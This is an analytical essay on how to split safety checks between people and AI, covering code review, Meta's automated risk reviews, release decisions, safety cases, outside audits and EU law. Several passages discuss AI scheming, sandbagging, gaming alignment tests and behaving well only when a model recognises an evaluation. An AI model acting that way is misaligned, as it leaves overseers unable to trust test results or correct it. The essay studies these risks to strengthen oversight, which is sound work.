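Bainbridge opposed a similar idea, making the computer fail more often on purpose, because she thought operators would stop trusting it. She described an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, since the operators made every decision themselves anyway and checking the aid only added to their work. Too many planted flaws could have this effect. In the example above, the engineer meets a real flaw every three months. One planted flaw a week would mean about 12 planted flaws for every real one, and an engineer who found a flaw would reasonably assume it was a test. The lab would have to make sure that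 reviewers report every flaw with the same urgency.

**Random full reviews.** Engineers could also read a random sample of changes closely, without help from the model. This resembles Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. An engineer who gets 40 changes a day could read two of them this way in half an hour. The lab would also learn what the automatic reviewer misses.

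Reviewing a few changes in full keeps engineers familiar with the code but gives them hardly any practice at finding serious flaws. If 1 change in 500 has a serious flaw, an engineer who fully reviews two changes a day will see about one a year. Old incidents would make better exercises, as long as the engineers don't already know them. Bainbridge recommended simulators for the same reason, but warned that no simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. She therefore argued that training should teach general strategies instead of particular responses, though she offered no test of either remedy.

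**Rotation.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention, and Mackworth's half-hour limit somewhat supports this. But rotation has a drawback when the work depends on context. In Bainbridge's account, operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. At Microsoft, by contrast, 30% of developers now limit their reviews to a smaller part of the codebase, and they rated this among the more helpful ways to manage their attention. A sensible compromise is for engineers to alternate between reviewing and writing code within the part they know.

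**Judging before seeing the model's view.** If anchoring is the problem, an engineer should record a verdict before opening the model's report. This remedy has better evidence than most of the others, since Berger and colleagues note that pairs reliably gain from combining separate judgments. But of the Microsoft developers who described how they use AI for reviewing, 79% use it to understand a change or guide their review, so it often influences what they look at. Newman and colleagues want tools to direct reviewers towards the riskiest parts of a change, but acknowledge that this may make people worse at finding flaws on their own.

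An engineer may need the model's help to understand a change of 2,000 lines. In that case, the model could describe how the parts fit together but withhold its assessment until the engineer has finished reviewing. The description could still mislead the engineer, but it would reveal less of that assessment. A lab could reserve this slower procedure for changes to logins, permissions and stored conversations.

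**More time for each item.** Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which people checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops recorded how people felt about each approach but didn't measure how many grading mistakes they caught.

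In the Microsoft survey, the two most highly rated ways to manage attention were allocating more time to reviews and being selective within a change, with about equal ratings. But more time is unlikely to be enough. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session, before they could have grown tired. An engineer with a full hour for a review may not use the time if they believe the model has already found everything.

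A lab that can adopt only one of these remedies should probably start with planted flaws, even though the evidence for them is weaker than for judging first. Planted flaws would show whether the lab's reviewers have a problem at all, and the lab could then use them to test the other remedies.

### Requiring a human reviewer, or forbidding one

Some organisations have rules on whether people review code. Newman and colleagues report that two groups require human review of every change: Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Both cite security and the need for someone to be responsible. By contrast, the company StrongDM's instructions to its agents include the line "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

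StrongDM's rule against human review is less reckless than it sounds. If people can't check a model's work properly but are asked to anyway, they will approve it without real scrutiny, and others may rely on that approval. A company that forbids human review avoids this problem, but it has to find other ways to learn whether its software works, such as testing what the finished program does.

Dropping human review also gives up two things that are hard to replace: a checker whose mistakes differ from the model's, and people who understand the code. One interviewee at Microsoft was reluctant to let his reviewing agent run on its own because reviewing is his main way of keeping up with the product. If StrongDM's agents ever produce a fault they can't repair, someone will have to take over a codebase that no person has been reading, which is an extreme case of Bainbridge's problem.

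Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 articles and online discussions about code review and reached a conclusion between the two positions. They theorise that AI can make software better or worse, depending on the team's expertise and how it organises its reviews. The theory is based on what developers and companies selling tools have written, and it still needs testing. But it fits the Microsoft results, where the developers with the heaviest loads had the most complaints.

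The value of a rule that a person must review every change depends on how much time and practice the reviewer has. Debian and OWASP can require a reviewer's approval, but the requirement will do little for security in a team where each reviewer gets 40 changes a day. Such a team would be safer if it required human review for fewer changes and planted flaws to check that reviewers were really reading them.

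## Meta's product risk reviews and allocation by cost

Meta reviews new features for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook before launch to assess whether they could expose users' data, harm children or help falsehoods spread. Until 2025, human assessors did almost all of this work, and product teams couldn't launch a feature without their agreement. AI now does the first pass in most reviews. This system is separate from RADAR, which approves code. Its results are harder to score than RADAR's because people can disagree about whether a feature was too risky even after it has launched.

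### The change in 2025

Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under this process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks the AI has identified and what the team must do about them. The team confirms that it has met these requirements, then launches. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but this is not the default, and the product team decides when to ask for human review.

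Meta therefore gave the assessment to a model and let product teams decide when to involve a person. It could have made the second change without AI, and much of the criticism from Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, concerns that change. Krieger said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He also said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". According to EMARKETER, The Information had already reported in February 2025 that privacy teams might lose their authority over launch delays.

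A questionnaire also limits what the model can catch. Suppose a team builds a feature for downloading old conversations, and the file includes messages that the other person has since deleted. The team didn't think of deleted messages, so it honestly answers that the feature reveals nothing new. If teams leave out the crucial fact in 20% of harmful projects, and the model catches 85% of the rest, its recall is 0.8 × 0.85, or 68%. A human assessor working from the same form would do no better without asking further questions, and Meta could have a model ask those too.

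Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that it audits them. The documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both could be true, since a change to a teenager's settings page may be trivial. But then a lot depends on who classifies a project as low-risk. An audit after launch can't undo a leak, though it can show Meta how often the system misses something.

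In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to a New York Times report cited in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). People would keep reviewing new and high risks. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product privacy, told staff that automation had made compliance more accurate and reliable. Molla, in *Meta says it’s replacing jobs with tech in new round of layoffs*, quotes him as concluding that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did".

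By the following spring, the system did more than read questionnaires. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, writes that it fills in documents, scans product proposals and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. It should therefore depend less on what a team remembers to mention. It also checks products against a library of policies and regulations from around the world. Protti gives no error rates for the AI or for the people who used to do the work.

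### What the settlement requires

Meta has a legal duty to review its products for privacy risks. In 2019 the US government accused Facebook, as Meta was then called, of violating a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), partly by misleading users about their control over their data. Facebook settled and accepted a stricter order.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta to conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. Meta must assess the risks and safeguards and record its decision. If a product poses a material risk, for instance because it is meant for minors or uses health data, Meta must also write a report that lists the safeguards it rejected and explains why.

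The order doesn't require a person to carry out the review, although the company must designate qualified employees, including the chief privacy officer for product, to be responsible for its privacy programme. It even tells the company to adjust the programme in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods".

Under the order, the company must also test its safeguards, including the privacy review, at least once a year. An independent assessor examines the whole programme every two years for 20 years and may not rely mainly on management's assurances. If Meta is complying, it should have evidence of how well its automated privacy reviews work, and the assessor should have examined some of it.

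However, these duties cover only users' information. In the order, "integrity" means protecting data from corruption, while Meta's integrity reviews deal with violent content and falsehoods. The order doesn't oblige Meta to review a feature for its effect on teenagers' mental health or on the spread of a rumour, so Meta has more freedom to automate the reviews in which harm is hardest to define.

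### Speed, coverage, consistency and cost

Meta's stated reasons for automating are reasonable. It conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and Protti writes that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could begin. Automation can shorten this work and apply the same standards to every product. But consistent reviews can still be inaccurate, for example if a model overlooks deleted messages in every project.

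Cost probably mattered too. CPO Magazine describes the October job cuts as part of cost-cutting measures. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would lay off 10% of its workforce, and its memo to staff cited efficiency and the need to "offset the other investments we're making", according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). But that memo wasn't specifically about risk reviews, and Meta was already introducing its instant decisions months before it cut the risk jobs. The desire to launch faster could explain the change even if the change had saved no money.

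If the AI is more accurate, as Protti told staff, comparison allocation and economic allocation both favour it. Outsiders can't check that accuracy claim without error rates for people and the AI on the same reviews.

Meta has published figures like these for content moderation, the removal of posts that break its rules. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes Meta as saying that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian that the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English. Both may be right, because average performance can improve while some groups of users get worse decisions. Neither account is evidence about product risk reviews, where cases are fewer and more varied.

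### Counting the cost of a miss

An invented example shows how economic allocation can go wrong. A company has 10,000 items to review, and 10 of them are harmful. People cost $50 an item and miss 10% of the harmful ones, while a model costs $0.50 an item and misses 15%. People would review everything for $500,000 and miss 1 harmful item on average, while the model would do it for $5,000 and miss 1.5.

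If the company compares only the cost of checking, it should choose the model, even if the model misses every harmful item. By the same logic, it should stop checking altogether, because that costs nothing.

A better count includes the harm. Let *H* be the average cost of letting one harmful item through:

total cost = cost of checking + harmful items missed × *H*

People cost $495,000 more than the model and stop an extra half a harmful item on average. They are therefore the cheaper choice once a miss costs more than $495,000 / 0.5, or $990,000. In general:

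break-even *H* = difference in price per item / (base rate × difference in miss rates)

Here that is $49.50 / (0.001 × 0.05). The result is very sensitive to the miss rates. If the model missed 11% instead of 15%, the break-even point would rise to almost $5 million. The company may not know the miss rates this precisely. If it tested people and the model on separate sets of 100 planted items, the model would have about a one in six chance of appearing at least as good as the people.

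### Screening against double checking

The company could also have the model read every item and people check only those it flags. If it flags 5%, people read 500 items instead of 10,000, and checking costs only $30,000. But a harmful item now gets through if either the model misses it or a person wrongly clears it. The model misses 1.5 harmful items and people clear 10% of the 8.5 it flags, so about 2.35 get through, which is more than with either people or the model alone.

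If people and the AI both check every item and either can block it, checking costs $505,000. A harmful item gets through only if both miss it, which happens to 10 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.15 items on average if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average rises to about 0.69.

Meta's public description of its reviews leaves unclear whether experts read every project or only what the AI flags. Protti writes that in most cases AI does "a first pass" while experts are "double checking for accuracy". Experts can correct the AI's false alarms either way, but they can find what it missed only if they read every project. Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", so experts probably don't read every project in full.

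A cheaper compromise is to have people read only the riskiest items, whether or not the model flags them. Suppose the company can rank items by risk well enough that the top tenth contains 6 of the 10 harmful ones. The model reads everything, people also read the top tenth, and either can block an item. Checking costs $55,000. About 0.6 harmful items get through from the 4 that only the model reads and 0.09 from the 6 that people also read, for a total of 0.69.

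| Arrangement | Cost of checking | Harmful items that get through | Total cost if a miss costs $100,000 | Total cost if a miss costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | $5,000 | 1.5 | $155,000 | $3,005,000 |
| People alone | $500,000 | 1 | $600,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Model screens, people read what it flags | $30,000 | 2.35 | $265,000 | $4,730,000 |
| Both read everything | $505,000 | 0.15 | $520,000 | $805,000 |
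| Model reads everything, people also read the riskiest tenth | $55,000 | 0.69 | $124,000 | $1,435,000 |

People alone are never the cheapest option in this example. Whenever they are cheaper overall than the model alone, adding the model as a second reader costs another $5,000 and prevents most of the remaining misses. So the $990,000 threshold matters only to a company that will use either people or the model, but not both. Having people read the riskiest tenth saves money once a miss costs more than about $62,000, while having them read the rest as well saves money only above about $830,000.

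Screening looks bad in the table because the totals leave out false alarms. About 491 of the 500 flagged items are harmless. If the model alone could block a launch, it would block all of these, whereas people who read the flagged items can release the harmless ones. At $100,000 a miss, screening is cheaper than the model alone if each wrongly blocked item costs the company more than about $220. At $2 million a miss, that threshold rises to about $3,500. Double checking keeps all the model's false alarms and adds people's own, so a company that uses it would need someone to hear appeals.

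### Rare disasters and other people's losses

All these totals depend on *H*, which a company will usually estimate from past incidents. That works badly if most of the damage comes from rare disasters. Suppose 999 in 1,000 harmful items cost $100,000 each when they get through, and the other one costs $5 billion. The true average is about $5.1 million. But a company that has recorded 50 such incidents has a 95% chance of never having seen the disaster, so it will probably put *H* at $100,000 and conclude that it can't afford to have people read everything.

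Losses on this scale do happen. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ruled that Meta must pay $25 billion for lying about its data privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The ruling concerned Meta's public statements, not a feature that an automated review had let through, so it shows only how large a privacy loss can be. If Meta did 50,000 reviews a year and each cost $5,000 in staff time, $25 billion would pay for 100 years of reviews.

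The average miss rate can mislead in the same way. A model that has learned from past reviews may catch nearly every familiar problem but miss new ones, which may also be the most damaging. Meta's policy of sending novel cases to people is sensible, provided somebody recognises that a case is novel. The product team may not notice, and the model is least reliable on these cases.

Economic allocation also tends to ignore harm to people outside the company. Suppose a miss does $2 million of damage, but the company bears only $200,000 of it and its users bear the rest. If the company has to choose between people and the model, it picks the model, because people cost $495,000 more and would save it an expected $100,000. If everyone's losses counted, people would save an expected $1 million, about twice their extra cost. A former Meta executive made this argument to NPR, saying that faster launches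 with less scrutiny make the company less likely to prevent "negative externalities", or costs that fall on others. Fines and lawsuits correct this only when someone discovers the harm and can trace it to the company.

### The cost of changing back

A yearly budget also leaves out how hard the choice may be to reverse. If the model turns out to be worse than expected, the company may not be able to return to human review at $50 an item, because by then its reviewers may have left and those who remain may have lost some of their skill.

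Suppose each miss costs the company $500,000, low enough that using the model costs less than using people in the original calculation. The company dismisses its reviewers and saves $495,000 a year. Then it launches a new kind of product, on which the model misses 40% of the harmful items, and needs nine months to rebuild a human team. In that time it reviews 7,500 items, about 7.5 of them harmful. The model lets 3 of these through, where the old team would have let through 0.75. The extra misses cost about $1.1 million, or more than two years' savings, not counting the cost of recruiting and training the new team. Keeping a small team of practised reviewers would be insurance against such a loss.

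Content moderation at Meta illustrates the problem. One insider told the Guardian they had repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about an issue before learning that those teams no longer existed. Other employees described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff.

Meta has already had to revise its expectations of AI elsewhere. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that the company planned to cut some teams by up to 60%, but cancelled the second round of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered. The timing was fortunate because cancelling a layoff is much cheaper than rebuilding a team.

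InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that Meta's code changes rose by 220% in a year, while the number of new or updated features reaching users rose by only 36%. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%, and the time staff spent fixing them rose by 70%. Incidents per code change therefore fell by more than half, while incidents per feature hardly changed. Incidents per feature is the better measure for product risk reviews, and by that measure Meta's products became neither safer nor noticeably more dangerous. But the total number of incidents, which is what users experience, still rose. Because the figures cover the whole company, they can't be used to isolate the effect of the automated reviews.

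### Jobs made of leftovers

Cost-based allocation can also leave people with jobs that make little sense. Inagaki (稲垣) points out that both leftover and economic allocation ignore the characteristics of the people who receive the tasks.

In a product risk review, allocating tasks by cost might leave one employee with three: correcting forms that the model can't parse, auditing a sample of last month's launches, and answering occasional questions about laws too new for the model. Each task costs less to leave with a person, but together they don't give the employee a full view of any product. When the feature for downloading conversations comes up for review, the product team might assume that the AI has considered deleted messages, while the AI has only the team's answers and the employee sees the feature a month after launch, if at all. This can happen without anyone neglecting a duty, because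 no one was assigned to consider the whole feature.

Instead of a fixed division of work, Inagaki suggests deciding when each party does a task, as well as who does it. A company could have people review a new kind of product for its first six months, then hand the reviews to the model once they have a record of what goes wrong. If the incident rate later rose, people would take the reviews back. This costs more than automating from the first day, but people review the products with which the model has the least experience.

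### What human review costs

The $50 an item used so far understates the cost of human review because it leaves out delay. If each item loses *D* dollars while it waits for a person, the harm at which people and the model break even rises from $990,000 to $990,000 + 20,000*D*. A delay that costs just $100 an item triples it to about $3 million. Delay can also hurt users, since some of the launches that Meta's reviewers handle are new safety features. Teenagers would go without a tool that protects them from strangers, for example, while it waits for review.

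People may also never get to some items, or may only glance at them. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company can't have both speed and quality without relying more on AI, because people can only get through so much work. She added that the automated systems need human checks.

Suppose the people in the example have time to read only 4,000 of the 10,000 items, chosen at random, and the rest launch unread. They miss 0.4 of the 4 harmful items they read, and the other 6 launch without review, so 6.4 harmful items get through. The model lets through only 1.5, even though it is the worse reviewer on any single item. People catch more than the model only if they can read over 94% of the items. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* makes a similar point about moderation, where AI can find violations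 on a scale that human review alone can't reach. The board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, still considers the shift toward AI risky.

This argument strongly supports having a model read every item, but it gives little reason to drop human review entirely. In the example, the team has time to read 4,000 items, and reading the riskiest tenth would take a quarter of that time. The team could spend the rest on a random sample of the other items, which would also show what the risk ranking misses.

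Once the model has cleared a feature, the company could also release it to 1% of users while a person reviews it, and widen the release if the person agrees. Most features would lose little time, and a harmful one would reach far fewer people before someone stopped it. If a feature could do irreversible damage even on a small scale, such as by exposing private messages, a person should review it before anyone can use it.

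## Release decisions and checks the law gives to people

Most checks in a safety review pipeline exist to catch mistakes, so it makes sense to ask whether a person or a model catches more of them. A few exist to make someone accountable for a decision. When a company releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, a person has to accept the remaining risk on the company's behalf. A model couldn't take on that responsibility, even if it judged the risk more accurately, because nobody could fire it or take it to court.

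### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by what would happen if the person did nothing. The involvement is constitutive if the process could not produce a decision without the person. It is corrective if the process would produce its decision anyway, but the person could prevent or change it. Codex's users had a constitutive role when the agent stopped until they approved a command. Meta's engineers have a corrective role during the delay before RADAR merges a change, when they can still intervene. These arrangements are at adjacent levels, 5 and 6, on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind.

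Under this definition, a mandatory sign-off is a gate even if the person signs everything. The definition covers only cause and effect, but a lab dividing up its checks also needs to know why the gate exists. OpenAI could replace Codex's users with a second model as checkers because their main job was to catch dangerous commands, which a model can also do. By contrast, in many countries a will is valid only if witnesses sign it, so software couldn't take a witness's place even if it were better at spotting forgeries.

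Comparing the strengths of people and AI can help decide who should have a switch, and who should be the gate if the gate exists only to catch errors. It can't help when a decision counts only because a particular person or body made it. Many gates both catch errors and require a decision from a particular person or body. For example, a manager who signs off on a launch may notice a flaw, and also becomes accountable for the launch. The company can have a model look for flaws and the manager sign off, but the manager is then accountable for checks that the model carried out.

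Corrective involvement can mean that a person intervenes before a decision takes effect, reviews past decisions and adjusts the system, or sets limits in advance. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model after release. It can do neither once it publishes the model's weights, so the release decision is then its last chance to prevent harm.

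### Who assembles the evidence, judges it and signs

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company assesses severe risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Tests before release estimate whether a model has reached a new risk tier. A model in the second tier for loss of control, for example, can insert hidden software flaws that expert reviewers miss.

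OpenAI calls its conclusion about whether a model has crossed a threshold a "holistic judgment" that considers how sound the tests were as well as their results. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. If the company finds the remaining risk acceptable, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

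Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra shows how much judgment this involves. OpenAI first thought Astra might have reached the highest level of cyberattack capability in the framework, and after more tests it concluded in September 2026 that Astra had, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this designation, which requires stronger safeguards.

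A model could take over some parts of such a decision more easily than others:

| Part of the decision | Who does it at OpenAI | What a model could do | What would still need a person or an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the evidence | Staff, sometimes with outside experts | Run tests, search logs, draft the report | Making sure that the model under test doesn't supply its own evidence unchecked |
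| Judging the evidence | The Safety Advisory Group | Argue for and against the conclusion | A judgment that no score can settle |
| Accepting the risk | The company's leadership | Point out conflicts with company rules | Sign-off |
| Overseeing the leadership | A committee of the board | Compare decisions with past ones | Authority over the leadership |
| Checking the company's claims | Outside assessors | Read records and repeat tests | Independence from the company |

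Comparison allocation works well for the first row, since a lab can measure whether a model runs tests more reliably than its staff. It is harder to apply to the second row, because that work is difficult to judge. In the other three rows, a higher score wouldn't give a model what the role requires.

A model could also watch for conditions that would invalidate OpenAI's reasons for accepting a risk. This is tedious work that people do badly. But someone still has to decide how to respond when one of these conditions arises, and the response may be to withdraw a product that millions of people use.

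### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

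Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Adding reviews before the final one is sensible because a model can do damage inside a company before anyone outside has used it.

Google DeepMind had already published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which it argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer doesn't want. DeepMind started from a theory that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

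Six outside reviewers examined this argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) praised its clarity but found important gaps. The case didn't define "severe harm" or specify which tools the model would have. The test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out that Gemini was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

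The reviewers challenged the theory with counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In each case, one bad change got past ordinary controls without any stealth. Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the loss from the CrowdStrike update probably exceeded it in Britain alone.

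Some invented numbers show why the theory matters as much as the tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and a 20% chance that each of the two sets of tests wrongly finds an ability missing. If the test errors are independent, the probability that the argument fails is:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 14%

Perfect tests would reduce the chance that the safety argument fails only to 10%. If sandbagging made both sets of tests wrong together, that chance would rise to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%. If the argument failed, the company would no longer have shown that the model is safe, though the model might not be dangerous.

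A model could do much of this reviewing, such as listing undefined terms, searching for counterexamples and writing the strongest case against release. In Kim and colleagues' study, models matched good human referees on similar work, though they tended to repeat one another's criticisms. Faster reviews would also help, because the six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on one round of comments. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a second round would end after the next model was out.

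Barrett and colleagues also found that doing parts of the analysis themselves, before seeing anyone else's, helped them understand the case and avoid groupthink. A board that received a finished critique from a model would miss this benefit.

Their most basic finding was that nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini or had written it only as research. The company has to name the decision the document supports and the person who relies on it, because better reviewing can't fix this problem.

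### What a good test result is worth

Models now often identify a situation as a possible test, and a model that behaves well only when it does so will look safer than it is. OpenAI's risk tiers take this into account, and even a model in the lowest tier for loss of control can recognise an evaluation if prompted and may subtly underperform if told to.

Barrett and colleagues judged each piece of evidence by asking whether it would be more likely if the safety claim were true than if it were false. Let *u* be the probability, before testing, that a model would behave badly in real use. Let *p*ᵤ be the chance that such a model passes the test, and *p*ₛ the chance that a well-behaved model passes. Then:

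P(behaves badly, given a pass) = *u**p*ᵤ / (*u**p*ᵤ + (1 − *u*)*p*ₛ)

Suppose *u* is 10% and a well-behaved model passes 95% of the time. A badly behaved one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and 95% if it does.

| Chance that the model recognises the test | Probability that it behaves badly, given a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 80% | 8.6% |
| 100% | 10% |

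In the first row, a pass reduces the risk to less than a quarter of what it was. In the last row, a pass provides no information, no matter how many times the same kind of test is repeated.

A lab can have another model search transcripts for signs that the tested model suspected a test, but a model may suspect one without saying so in the transcript. Somebody therefore has to estimate how often that happens and decide how much to trust a good result. A person has no proven advantage over a model here, because neither can check the estimate against a known answer. But whoever signs the release has to know that the rate is an estimate.

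Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether good scores only mean that training taught the models to game the tests. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Cotra worries that it is premature to talk about outsiders "verifying" safety while companies make so few claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute.

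### Outside assessors

A developer gains from releasing its model, so others have reason to doubt its assessment of the risk. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare self-assessment to companies "grading their own homework". They want auditors to have access to staff and confidential records, disclose their financial ties, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

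None of these requirements concerns whether people are better than machines. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, and suggest that AI could summarise information too sensitive to share directly. It matters who controls that AI, though. If Anthropic's model summarised Anthropic's records for the auditors, the company being audited would have built the tool that determines what they see.

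In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, and shouldn't own shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require some redactions.

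METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this would protect information that could help other developers move faster. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

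METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended on that material. This is an important protection, but readers of the November report still had to take much of its reasoning on trust. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a different assessor might have reached a different view. A model could have read the same records, perhaps faster, but readers would then need a reason to trust that model and whoever ran it.

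OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal chat. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

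OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Restrictions may be reasonable at the start of a pilot. But Von Arx's point about employees is strong, because employees can tell an assessor what to look for. An assessor who sees only what the company has selected could miss a serious problem, however skilled they are, and so could a more capable model with the same access.

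### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or act as safety components in certain products. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

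Baum and Laux interpret this as a demand for a working switch. Most of the article fits that description, but it also contains a gate for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

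The scope of Article 14 matters more than its start date for an AI lab's own checks. The Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, and an automated code reviewer isn't a high-risk system. Article 14 therefore doesn't require a person to review code, approve an agent's command or sign off on a model's release. A lab that sold software for screening job applicants would have to design that product for human oversight, but it could still use a model to check the product's code.

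Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and the EU has a code of practice to help them comply. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code's eighth commitment requires companies that sign it to define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how well they manage severe risks. Companies must report the results to their board or an equivalent body, but they can decide who does the assessment and how to organise it.

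The code assigns responsibility for the work without specifying whether people or machines do it. OpenAI's framework gives oversight "for EU purposes" to the board of its Irish subsidiary. This makes clear who is responsible in Europe, but not whether that board could stop the parent company from releasing a model elsewhere.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies use internal auditors who report directly to the board. The auditors could check the models, the security systems around them, or the company's decision-making. Checks of a model cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people find new ways around its safeguards. Checks of decision-making cost less, last longer, and could reveal whether anyone really has the power to hold back a release.

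### When the required person has no influence

Requiring a person's approval can make matters worse. Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms rest on the untested assumption that people can do so. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote his warning that such rules let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". The EU's data protection law restricts certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a company may try to avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything.

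The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

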